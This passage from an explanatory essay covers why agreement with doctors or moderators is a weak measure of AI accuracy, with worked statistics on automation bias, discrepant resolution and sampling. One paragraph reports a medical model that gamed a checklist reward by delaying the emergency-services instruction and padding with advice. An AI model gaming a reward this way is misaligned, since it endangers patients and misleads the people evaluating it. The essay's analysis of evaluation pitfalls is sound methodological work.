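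Shahriar also asks why 114 of the 199 disagreements needed a third adjudicator if the complaints were so simple. The study reports a kappa of 0.756 between adjudicators, but this is based on their final scores. In disputed cases, they gave those scores after discussing the case, so the kappa probably overstates how well they would have agreed independently.

The rating scale may have favoured the AI too. A decision had to follow clinical guidelines to be rated optimal, and K Health had built guideline-based rules into its AI. Kaul and Khurshid argue that guidelines set general professional standards and don't describe the best treatment for each patient. They cite large studies in which doctors followed guidelines only 55–60% of the time. Some of those departures were surely mistakes, but others may have suited the patient. The adjudicators were supposed to consider each patient's circumstances,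 but they had only a transcript of the video call and no information about how patients fared afterwards.

These weaknesses leave the AI's ten-point advantage in doubt, but the study still shows why a regulator shouldn't interpret 57% agreement as a 43% error rate. The adjudicators rated the AI's recommendations optimal or reasonable in 86% of visits, compared with 79% for the doctors' decisions.

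### Agreeing with doctors as often as they agree with each other

Where doctors agree with each other only 75% of the time, requiring an AI to agree with them 98% of the time makes little sense. A fairer standard is that the AI should agree with doctors as often as they agree with each other, which the State of Utah says Doctronic's AI does.

If everyone's mistakes are independent, agreement is a good standard, because an AI that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is also as accurate as they are. For example, two doctors who are each wrong in 10% of yes-or-no diagnoses will disagree in 18% of them (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). An AI that disagrees with each doctor in 18% of cases must also be wrong in 10%.

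But doctors with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the two doctors are each wrong in 10% of cases and share half of those mistakes. They now disagree in only 10% of cases. An AI that is never wrong also disagrees with each doctor in 10% of cases. So does an AI that is wrong in 20% of cases, if those include every case that either doctor gets wrong. Both systems meet the standard, although the second makes twice as many mistakes as either doctor.

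Equal agreement can also hide different kinds of mistake. GPT-4.1, the HealthBench grader, meets the standard according to the benchmark's developers. Kaul and Khurshid's counts for the questions about factual errors make it possible to check what that means in practice:

| Agreement with a clinician's verdict | By a second clinician | By GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All verdicts | 75% | 79% |
| When the clinician found no factual error | 84% | 92% |
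| When the clinician found a factual error | 42% | 29% |

Overall, GPT-4.1 does slightly better than a second clinician. But when a clinician finds a factual error, GPT-4.1 is less likely than a second clinician to find one too. GPT-4.1 passed 246 (55%) of the 451 answers in which both clinicians found errors. Some of the clinicians' objections may have been mistaken. Still, a company that used GPT-4.1 to screen medical answers would want to know that it is more lenient than clinicians, which the overall comparison doesn't show.

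The standard is also easiest to meet where doctors are least reliable. If two doctors disagree on half of a set of yes-or-no cases, an AI that tosses a coin will agree with them as often as they agree with each other.

### Blinded panels

A panel of experts can provide a better reference decision than a single doctor. If three doctors are each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, a majority of them will be wrong in only 2.8%. With five doctors, the figure falls to 0.9%. Panel members who don't know what the AI decided can't favour or penalise it.

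It is hard to hide from reviewers whether a recommendation came from the AI or a doctor. Zeltzer and colleagues could not do so because the AI's recommendations were in a structured format that the doctors' notes only partly shared. Someone would first have had to rewrite both in the same format. Panels also take up a lot of experts' time. The K Health adjudicators carried out 684 individual reviews at about 20 minutes each, or roughly 228 hours, for a study of 461 visits.

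A larger panel also can't correct mistakes that all its members make. If 5% of cases mislead every doctor, even a panel of 100 will be wrong at least that often. A panel that saw only the information Doctronic's AI gathered would have this problem.

### Estimating accuracy without knowing the truth

Statisticians have also developed ways to estimate how accurate several raters are when nobody knows the right answers. These methods, called latent-class models, treat the true class of each case, such as safe or unsafe, as a hidden ("latent") variable.

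Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979, for use when several people judge the same cases. A computer can start by treating the majority answer in each case as correct, and use those answers to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the probable answer to each case, giving more weight to the more reliable raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

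Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two raters can be enough to estimate each rater's accuracy if they judge two groups with different base rates. A two-by-two table of their answers for one group provides three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the base rate and each rater's sensitivity and specificity. A second group provides three more numbers and adds only one unknown, its base rate, as long as each rater performs equally well in both groups. That makes six numbers for six unknowns. A regulator might apply this to an AI and a doctor who both judge renewals at a general clinic and at a clinic for complicated patients. But both might do worse on complicated patients, which would violate the assumption of equal performance.

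In their basic forms, both methods also assume that raters err independently, meaning that among cases with the same true answer, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The K Health study suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong. The adjudicators rated 2.8% of the AI's recommendations and 4.6% of the doctors' decisions potentially harmful. If these errors were independent, both would be potentially harmful in about 0.13% of visits, or fewer than one of the 461. Both were rated potentially harmful in 1.8% of visits, or about eight. Difficult cases may have misled both the AI and the doctor, or some doctors may have followed the AI's advice. The numbers are small, and the same adjudicators rated both sides, which could have increased the overlap.

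A latent-class model can underestimate error rates when doctors and an AI make the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors agree with each other in 82% of cases and an AI agrees with each of them in 90%. If the model assumes that errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, it will estimate that each doctor is wrong in 10% of cases and the AI in none. But if all three gave the same wrong answer in another 5% of cases, the model would count those answers as correct because they were unanimous. The agreement rates would be the same, but the AI would actually be wrong in 5% of cases and each doctor in 15%.

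More elaborate models allow for shared mistakes, but they need further assumptions about how common such mistakes are. Agreement data alone can't confirm those assumptions, so someone has to establish the truth by other means in at least some cases, including some where every rater agreed.

### Reviewing only the disagreements

When time for expert review is limited, it makes sense to start with the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree, because mistakes are more common among them. One research review summarised in *Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* found that pathologists mistook at most 3.2% of benign breast lesions for DCIS in studies of consecutive, random or stratified samples. In studies of cases selected for a second opinion, the figure was up to 34%.

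Reviewing cases where the AI and the experts disagree is a good way to find mistakes, but reviewing only those cases, as in Doctronic's 2025 study, can only raise the AI's score.

Reviewing only the cases where the AI and the doctor disagree can make the AI's sensitivity look much higher than it is. Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are unsafe. The AI and the doctor each stop 20 of them and approve the other ten, and neither stops any safe requests. Six of the misses are the same, so the two disagree on eight requests: four that only the AI stopped and four that only the doctor stopped. A perfect panel reviews those eight and finds them all unsafe. The record now contains 24 known unsafe requests, of which the AI stopped 20, so its sensitivity appears to be 83%. The true figure is 67%, because the panel never reviewed the six unsafe requests that both approved.

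The more mistakes the AI and the doctor share, the better the AI looks. If they missed the same ten requests, they would never disagree and the panel would have nothing to review. The record would show 20 unsafe requests, all stopped by the AI, for an apparent sensitivity of 100%. The doctor's record would be inflated in the same way, but regulators often hold the AI to a fixed threshold, so it could pass because the doctor missed the same requests.

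The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution. It tells companies not to use the revised results to estimate a test's sensitivity, specificity or agreement.

The remedy is to review a random sample of the agreements as well and weight the sampled cases to represent those left out. Zeltzer and colleagues did this when they reviewed 85 of the 262 visits in which the AI and the doctor agreed, counting each one as about three visits. Finding rare mistakes requires much larger samples. In the example with six shared misses, the AI and the doctor both approved 976 requests. A random tenth of those would contain 0.6 of the shared misses on average, and more than half of such samples would contain none.

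## When the expert has already seen the AI's answer

A doctor who checks an AI's recommendation usually reads it before forming an opinion. This can change the doctor's decision, and the trial then compares the recommendation with that decision. The American College of Physicians raised this problem in its letter about the Doctronic trial, warning of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Automation bias may also have increased agreement in the 2025 study by Hayat and colleagues, where clinicians had training on Doctronic's system and received its notes before each visit.

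### How objections disappear

Suppose a patient asks to renew a drug for high blood pressure. The AI questions the patient, writes a summary and recommends renewal. A doctor who read only the patient's answers would notice that the last kidney test was two years ago and ask for a new one. A doctor who has also seen the recommendation may not think of the test, or may think of it and assume that the AI has already taken it into account. Either way, the doctor approves the renewal, and the trial records the decision as agreement with the AI.

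The effect on the agreement rate is easy to calculate:

observed agreement = independent agreement + (1 − independent agreement) × share of objections dropped

Independent agreement is how often the doctor would have agreed without seeing the AI's answer. If it is 90%, the doctor would have objected to 100 of 1,000 requests. If the doctor drops 85 of those objections after seeing the AI's answer, recorded agreement is 98.5%. That is enough to pass Utah's first threshold for Legion Health, although the doctor's own judgement differs from the AI's on one request in ten.

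| Observed agreement when doctors drop: | No objections | 50% | 85% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agreement 98% | 98% | 99% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Independent agreement 90% | 90% | 95% | 98.5% | 99.5% |
| Independent agreement 80% | 80% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| Independent agreement 60% | 60% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

An observed agreement rate of 98% could therefore come from an excellent AI with stubborn reviewers or a poor AI with compliant ones. Doctronic's reviewers did sometimes object, questioning 9% of the AI's recommendations and 31% of its escalations. But if seeing the AI's answer made them drop as many objections to its recommendations as they raised, they would have agreed with 82% of those recommendations on their own, instead of 91%.

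The share of objections that doctors drop after seeing the AI's answer can also change during a trial. Doctors who have seen several hundred sound recommendations may check the next one less carefully. If doctors working independently would still agree with the AI 90% of the time, but the share of objections they drop grows from 50% to 90%, observed agreement rises from 95% to 99%, and the AI appears to have improved.

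Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect directly, though with paid online workers instead of experts. The workers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Workers who didn't see the labels GPT-4 had proposed chose 40% of them, while the groups who saw them chose 81–87%. By the formula, seeing the proposals removed 68–78% of the disagreements.

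The task was deliberately ambiguous, and a doctor who spots a dangerous drug interaction would presumably be harder to sway.

The workers also agreed more with one another. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the screen highlighted those labels in advance. This matters for Utah's plan to compare disagreements between the AI and doctors with disagreements among doctors. If both doctors have read the AI's answer, their agreement with each other is inflated too.

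### Missing information and the cost of objecting

A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey covered automation in aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review treated over-reliance on automation as a problem of attention and found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when their mental workload is high. A doctor working through a long queue of refill requests is in that position.

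Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls commission and omission errors. A doctor makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the AI didn't prompt them to. In the blood pressure example, forgetting the kidney test is an omission error.

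Missing information can also raise the agreement rate, even when the expert is unbiased. Suppose 12 of 1,000 requests are unsafe for reasons that appear only in health records the AI never obtained. A careful doctor who has the AI's file but not its recommendation will approve all 12, as the AI did. This raises independent agreement in the formula, so hiding the recommendation would not reveal the problem. The doctor would need another source, such as the full record or a conversation with the patient. Even a complete transcript can help, because the AI's summary may leave out something the patient said.

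Doctors may also notice a problem but decide not to object, because an objection may require a written explanation, delay the patient's medicine and create work for a colleague, such as the second doctor in the Doctronic trial. The reviewers in that trial also worked for Doctronic, which benefits from high agreement. But a doctor who might take the blame for a bad prescription has a reason to object. More training in how AI fails would do little to change these incentives. It might help to pay reviewers the same for an objection as for an approval, or to have someone other than the vendor employ them.

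People can accept advice that they don't fully trust. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mainly with nurses, participants gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings on average but still accepted half of them. The researchers suggest that people may accept a recommendation because it is plausible, saves effort or is hard to check. Acceptance for any of these reasons still counts as agreement.

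### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often reviewers catch an AI's mistakes by planting some. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

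| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures compare different mammograms, so they don't show how well the same radiologists would have graded the 12 difficult ones without a suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also warns against applying the results directly to practice, since the AI was simulated. It was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms, far more often than a company would accept in a product, though this might equally have made the radiologists more suspicious of its suggestions than they would be at work.

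Language models can mislead doctors in the same way, even doctors who have learned about the models' weaknesses. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from summer 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

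Physicians offered error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. That is an average over six cases, so if the errors only lowered scores on the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases averaged about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

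A third experiment is closer to checking refill requests. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and planted errors in four of the drafts (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. They caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), and were about equally bad at catching false statements and omissions.

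A similar catch rate would inflate the measured agreement in the running example, where the AI approves ten unsafe requests out of 1,000. If the reviewing doctor catches three of them and accepts everything else, the trial records 99.7% agreement, although a perfect expert would agree with the AI only 99% of the time. Recorded agreement rises when doctors check less carefully, and it would reach 100% if they caught none of the errors.

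### Experiments that found little bias

Some reviewers are harder to mislead. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked aneurysms where there were none. Of the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both times. That result is encouraging, but it rests on 30 readings in each condition.

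Küper and colleagues' 2025 study of 223 dermatologists also found low reliance on AI. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations* suggests that its own results may differ because the dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own field.

In the largest of these experiments, a randomised trial, pathologists made diagnoses with and without AI. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that they gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, and 12 of 120 is 10%. This is still far lower than the rate in the mammography experiment. The true rate is probably somewhat higher than 10%, because the pathologists would have got some of the 120 wrong without help.

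### When deferring is the right decision

Automation bias will usually improve a doctor's decisions when the AI is more accurate than the doctor. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured both the benefit and the harm. They gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from an AI called CORA and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

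In 171 of the 736 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right. The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physicians gave up their correct answers in 17. The physicians therefore gave way in 127 of these 219 disagreements, or 58%. A trial that measured agreement would count all 127 in CORA's favour, although the physicians replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 17 of them.

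Chanda and colleagues argue that the physicians did not defer indiscriminately, because they kept about two-thirds of their correct answers when CORA was wrong. But whether they did so depended heavily on the citations. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported CORA's wrong one, but in only eight of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found CORA convincing may have been readier to see support. Still, adding sources or explanations doesn't reliably protect against automation bias. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations.

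Suppose an AI is right in 95% of cases and a doctor in 85%. If the doctor can't tell which disagreements are the AI's mistakes, patients get the best care when the doctor always accepts the AI's answer. The agreement rate will then be 100%, but it would also be 100% if the AI were right only half the time and the doctor still accepted every answer. Whether the doctor should defer depends on the AI's accuracy, which the trial was meant to measure.

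### How to measure the effect

*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that official guidance on medical AI often calls for human oversight without explaining how to tell whether it works. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output. A company or regulator can use several methods to test whether oversight works.

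In **blinded parallel decisions**, the doctor records a decision before seeing the AI's answer, then sees it and may change the decision. Comparing the first decision with the AI's answer measures independent agreement, and the changes show how many objections the doctor dropped. Chanda and colleagues used this method. Researchers can also ask why a reviewer switched to the AI's answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents sometimes changed a grade because the AI had pointed out something they had missed. That is a better sign than changing it because they trusted the AI more than themselves, which they also sometimes did.

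Deciding before seeing the AI's answer need not take much longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Those who decided first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, and had a final score of 82%, compared with 85%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although the trial was too small to detect a gap of a few points in scores. However, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, so deciding first may somewhat reduce accuracy there.

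The AI must not see the clinician's answer either. Everett and colleagues compared 29 cases in which the AI received the clinician's diagnoses first with 29 in which it answered first. All three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. The AI was influenced even though the researchers had told it to ignore the clinician's answer.

Another option is to have the same people judge the same cases twice. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read mammograms without AI, then read them again with AI after a six-week break meant to let them forget the images. This works for stored images but not when a patient is waiting for a prescription.

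In random concealment, the software hides the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases, and the company compares agreement in those cases with agreement in the rest. Because the choice is random, the two groups should be equally difficult. Suppose doctors agree with the AI on 98.5% of 800 requests where they see its recommendation and 90% of 200 where they don't. Disagreement falls from 10% to 1.5% when the recommendation is visible, so doctors have apparently dropped 85% of their objections. The gap of 8.5 percentage points has a margin of error of about four. In a trial of 250 requests with 50 recommendations hidden, the margin would be about as large as the gap, so Legion's first stage is too short for a precise result.

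If a study hides the AI's recommendation from some doctors, it should also hide the AI's summary, whose emphasis can reveal the recommendation, for example by describing a patient as "stable with no concerns". Those doctors should work from the patient's own answers. Once they have decided, the software can show them the recommendation, so that no patient loses the benefit of the AI's advice.

A company can test its reviewers by seeding known errors among the AI's real recommendations and counting how many the reviewers catch. The seeded errors should involve invented patients or closed cases, so that a missed one can't affect anyone's care. The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers have missed. If doctors catch 20 of 60 seeded errors, along with three real ones, there were probably about nine real errors, and the doctors missed about six. This estimate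 assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones. If they are harder to spot, the doctors probably missed more than six.

Seeding deliberate errors works best when they are rare, because reviewers who see one every few minutes will become more alert than usual. It also needs a comparison group. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* counted a response as automation bias if it matched the AI's deliberately wrong suggestion. But some doctors would have made the same mistake alone, and only a group that judges the cases without the suggestion can show how many.

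**Time spent per review** is the easiest measure to collect, because the software can log it automatically. A doctor who approves a long patient history in five seconds has not read it. But a longer review doesn't prove that the doctor thought independently. In Schroeder and colleagues' main experiment, workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent an average of 66–79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 for those who did not. An extra question about the suggestions may explain the difference, but the workers still accepted most of them. Time is more useful for finding reviews that need a second look, such as a series of very quick approvals at the end of a shift.

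### When influenced decisions train the next version

Companies can use doctors' decisions to train or test the next version of an AI. If the current version influenced those decisions, its mistakes can become the standard for the next one. An AI's test score can also rise when the people labeling the data have seen its suggestions. In a study by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama, another language model, rose likewise from 0.44 to 0.79.

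Seeing GPT-4's suggestions also changed what people found in the conversations. People who worked alone found four excerpts in which someone spoke of basing vaccine decisions on data, while those who had seen the suggestions found 19.

If doctors catch three of the AI's ten misses in the running example, the record contains 23 requests labelled unsafe, and the other seven unsafe requests are labelled "safe to renew". Measured against this record, the AI's sensitivity appears to be 87% instead of 67%.

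Now suppose the company tests two candidates for the next version against the same record:

| | Unsafe requests stopped | Agreement with the record | True errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate that has learned the record perfectly | 23 of 30 | 100% | 7 |
| Candidate that makes no mistakes | 30 of 30 | 99.3% | 0 |

The perfect candidate loses because the record counts seven of its correct decisions as needless escalations. The first candidate is still better than the original AI, which missed ten, so learning from influenced decisions doesn't necessarily make a system worse. As long as doctors catch some errors, later versions can keep improving. But the errors doctors overlook will remain, and if doctors trust each new version more than the last, they will catch fewer.

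The same can happen when a second AI does the checking. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that writes up medical visits and leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. If the AI that grades the notes doesn't check for such instructions, the note passes. A team that keeps whichever prompt gets the highest grades may then make the omission more common, even without retraining the model.

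Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which something similar happened in training. A model earned points for each item on a checklist for medical consultations. It could delay the most important instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the lost points with more advice. Its answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's when judged by physicians' separate criteria.

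To limit the problem, Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend recording where each training label came from and having people who don't know the AI's verdict check a random sample, including cases the AI labelled itself. For doctors' decisions, the record would also have to show whether the doctor had seen the AI's answer first. The researchers also recommend comparing each new version with the old one on a sealed set of cases that played no part in development. Once developers revise the system in response to results on that set, the set is no longer independent, so they can't keep reusing it.

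## Content moderation: rare violations and contested rules

Social media companies also train and test their AI on human decisions, in this case those of moderators who apply the company's rules. To measure accuracy, a company typically has auditors or policy specialists relabel a sample of the posts the AI has judged. It reports the share of matching decisions as "accuracy", although this is an agreement rate. The figure depends heavily on which posts are in the sample, and also on the rule the specialists apply, which the people affected may reject.

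### One million posts

Suppose users publish 1,000,000 posts in a day and 5,000 of them (0.5%) break the rules. An AI finds half of these violations and wrongly removes 0.1% of the other posts.

| | Breaks the rules | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI removes | 2,500 | 995 | 3,495 |
| AI leaves up | 2,500 | 994,005 | 996,505 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI agrees with a perfect auditor on 99.65% of posts, but it leaves up half the violations, and about 28% of its removals are wrong. Because only 0.5% of posts are violations, an AI that removed nothing would still agree with the auditor on 99.5% of posts.

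No company can relabel a million posts a day, so auditors work from a sample. The choice of sample changes the result:

| Posts in the sample | Agreement with a perfect auditor | What the sample cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Removed posts only | 71.5% | How many violations stayed up |
| Posts left up only | 99.75% | How many removals were wrong |
| Half removed, half left up | 85.6% | Agreement on ordinary traffic, unless the company reweights the results |
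| Random sample of all posts | 99.65% | Sensitivity, unless the sample is very large |

Auditors can measure precision, the share of removals that were correct, by checking a sample of removed posts. This takes relatively few reviews, because every post in the sample is a possible mistake, but an AI could score well by removing only the most blatant violations. A random sample of all posts can reveal both wrongful removals and missed violations, but 1,000 posts would include only about five violations. If the AI had caught three of the five, its true sensitivity, the share of all violations it catches, could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Auditors would need about 19,000 random posts to estimate sensitivity to within ten percentage points.

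Counting posts also ignores how many people see them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) examined tweets from one day in September 2022. Two-thirds of the hateful ones received no likes, replies or shares in their first ten minutes, while the most popular 11% received 80% of the engagement. If the 5,000 violations in the example followed this pattern, an AI that found half of them could prevent more than 80% of the engagement or less than 20%, depending on which half it found.

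### Three samples from Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes both its posts and its moderation labels, so outsiders can test its moderation. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues drew several samples of 1,000 posts from 2025 and judged each post under Bluesky's policy. They compared their verdicts with those of Bluesky's moderation service, which combines software with human moderators.

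In a random sample, 2.7% of posts were unsafe, and the service had caught 12% of those. In a sample of posts that the service had already labelled, its sensitivity was 100% because the sample contained nothing it had missed. The third sample consisted of unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones. About 35% of them were unsafe, and the service's sensitivity was 0% because it had labelled none of them. Only the random sample measures how much the service catches in ordinary traffic.

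Majumdar and colleagues also tested language models that can read images, giving each model Bluesky's policy. Their published rates for the random sample translate into roughly these counts:

| | Unsafe posts found, out of 27 | Safe posts flagged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nothing | 0 | 0 | 97.3% |
| Bluesky's service | 3 | 0 | 97.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 | 95.4% |

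Bluesky's service and Gemini 3.5 have the same agreement rate, although Gemini found six times as many unsafe posts. GPT-5.6 has a lower agreement rate than a program that flags nothing. Whether Gemini is preferable to the existing service depends on how much harm would be prevented by finding the 15 additional unsafe posts and how much the 15 wrongly flagged users would lose.

### How far human reviewers agree

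The people who supply the reference decisions often disagree. For the Twitter study, Tonneau and colleagues hired trained native speakers, three for each language or country, to label 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral under the company's policy. Agreement (kappa) was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 in Spanish to 0.65 in Turkish. For scams, average kappa across languages was only 0.25. Raw agreement on scams exceeded 97% because nearly every tweet was plainly not a scam.

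The annotators disagreed most about the tweets that mattered most, the hateful ones. In one analysis, all three annotators had flagged only 103 of the 423 tweets that the study finally classed as hateful. Two had flagged another 151, and just one had flagged the remaining 169, which were classed as hateful after discussion or a check by the lead researcher. On average, a single annotator had flagged about 61% of the 423 tweets, so an AI that exactly imitated one trained annotator would, on average, miss more than a third of them.

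Reviewers can agree well overall and still disagree about the hard cases. In the Bluesky study, two of the researchers labelled every post independently, with a kappa of 0.81. They then judged which decision was better on posts where two AI models had reached different decisions, and kappa fell to 0.27. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other safe, the researchers preferred the same decision only 40% of the time. None of the labellers was a professional moderator, so specialists might do better.

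### Language models against human labels

Results vary with the policy, the language and the dialect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) compares human labels with those of Anthropic's Haiku model on 1.25 million comments from news sites. Haiku caught 65% of the comments that people had labelled toxic and flagged 19% of the rest, for a kappa of 0.25. It flagged 22.3% of comments overall, which implies that people had labelled about 7.5% toxic. Haiku therefore agreed with the human labels on about 80% of comments, but nearly four in five of its flags were wrong by those labels. Part of the gap arises because Haiku applied its own threshold for what counts as toxic.

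A clearer policy can narrow that gap. Majumdar and colleagues found that adding detailed rules to the models' instructions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and brought their decisions closer to human decisions. Specialised safety models did worse than general ones. Shieldstral, for example, caught 96% of the unsafe posts in the random sample but flagged 34% of all posts.

A model's performance in English is a poor guide to its performance in other languages. Tonneau and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 could catch most hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones, and that models did particularly badly in non-European languages. They scored older classifiers by average precision, which is close to 1 if a system ranks hateful tweets above all others. The best classifier scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. Human annotators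 agreed most in Turkish, so ambiguous tweets can't explain its low score.

Dialect matters too, especially when a community uses a slur about itself in a friendly or proud way. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. No system reliably agreed with their judgments, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions. The systems, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

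### Errors under a disputed rule

A moderation decision can be wrong only against some standard, and platforms choose a standard that is easy to apply consistently. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, explains that companies largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion. Policy teams write rules meant to leave as little as possible to personal judgement. Agreement with a policy specialist therefore measures how consistently the AI applies the rules as their writers understand them.

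Suppose a platform bans a slur in every context, and an AI removes all 1,000 posts that contain it. Members of the group it targets were using it affectionately in 600 of those posts. The AI agrees with the rule-writer on 100% of the posts and with that group on 40%.

Even written policies differ on posts that use a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. Chance and Chang point out that the policy behind Meta's LlamaGuard 3 prohibits content that demeans people for characteristics such as race, which these posts don't do. The policy for Google's ShieldGemma explicitly names racial slurs but allows positive references to a protected group. A moderator could correctly remove a post under one policy and correctly leave it up under the other.

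Consistency is still valuable because it lets users predict what a platform will remove and gives people who post the same thing the same treatment. Clear rules also help reviewers agree. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), Arabic speakers judged posts about the Palestine-Israel conflict that Facebook had removed. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52 when they applied Facebook's standards and 0.37 when they gave their own opinions.

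A company can create agreement by choosing reviewers who think alike. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of attitudes to reclaimed language, cites research in which amateurs labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, even after both groups were trained. It treats disagreement between annotators as evidence of real differences between communities, which are lost when a single "correct" label discards the minority's view. A company that averages out those differences may get a higher accuracy figure without treating anyone more fairly.

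### What the EU requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to report regularly on their moderation, including the accuracy and error rate of their automated systems, according to the European Commission. Platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU must also break down their accuracy indicators by official EU language. A common template for the reports took effect on July 1, 2025, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*. The first reports to use it cover the second half of that year. The template also covers government orders, users' notices, removals, appeals and the number of human moderators.

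Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results for the eight largest social networks. The first three columns of figures below come from the companies. The last is a calculation of how common violations must have been in the cases behind them. An error is either a missed violation or a wrongly flagged post, so if all three figures describe the same cases:

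share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 2 × sensitivity + sensitivity / precision)

| | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% | 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 2% or less |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
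| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible |

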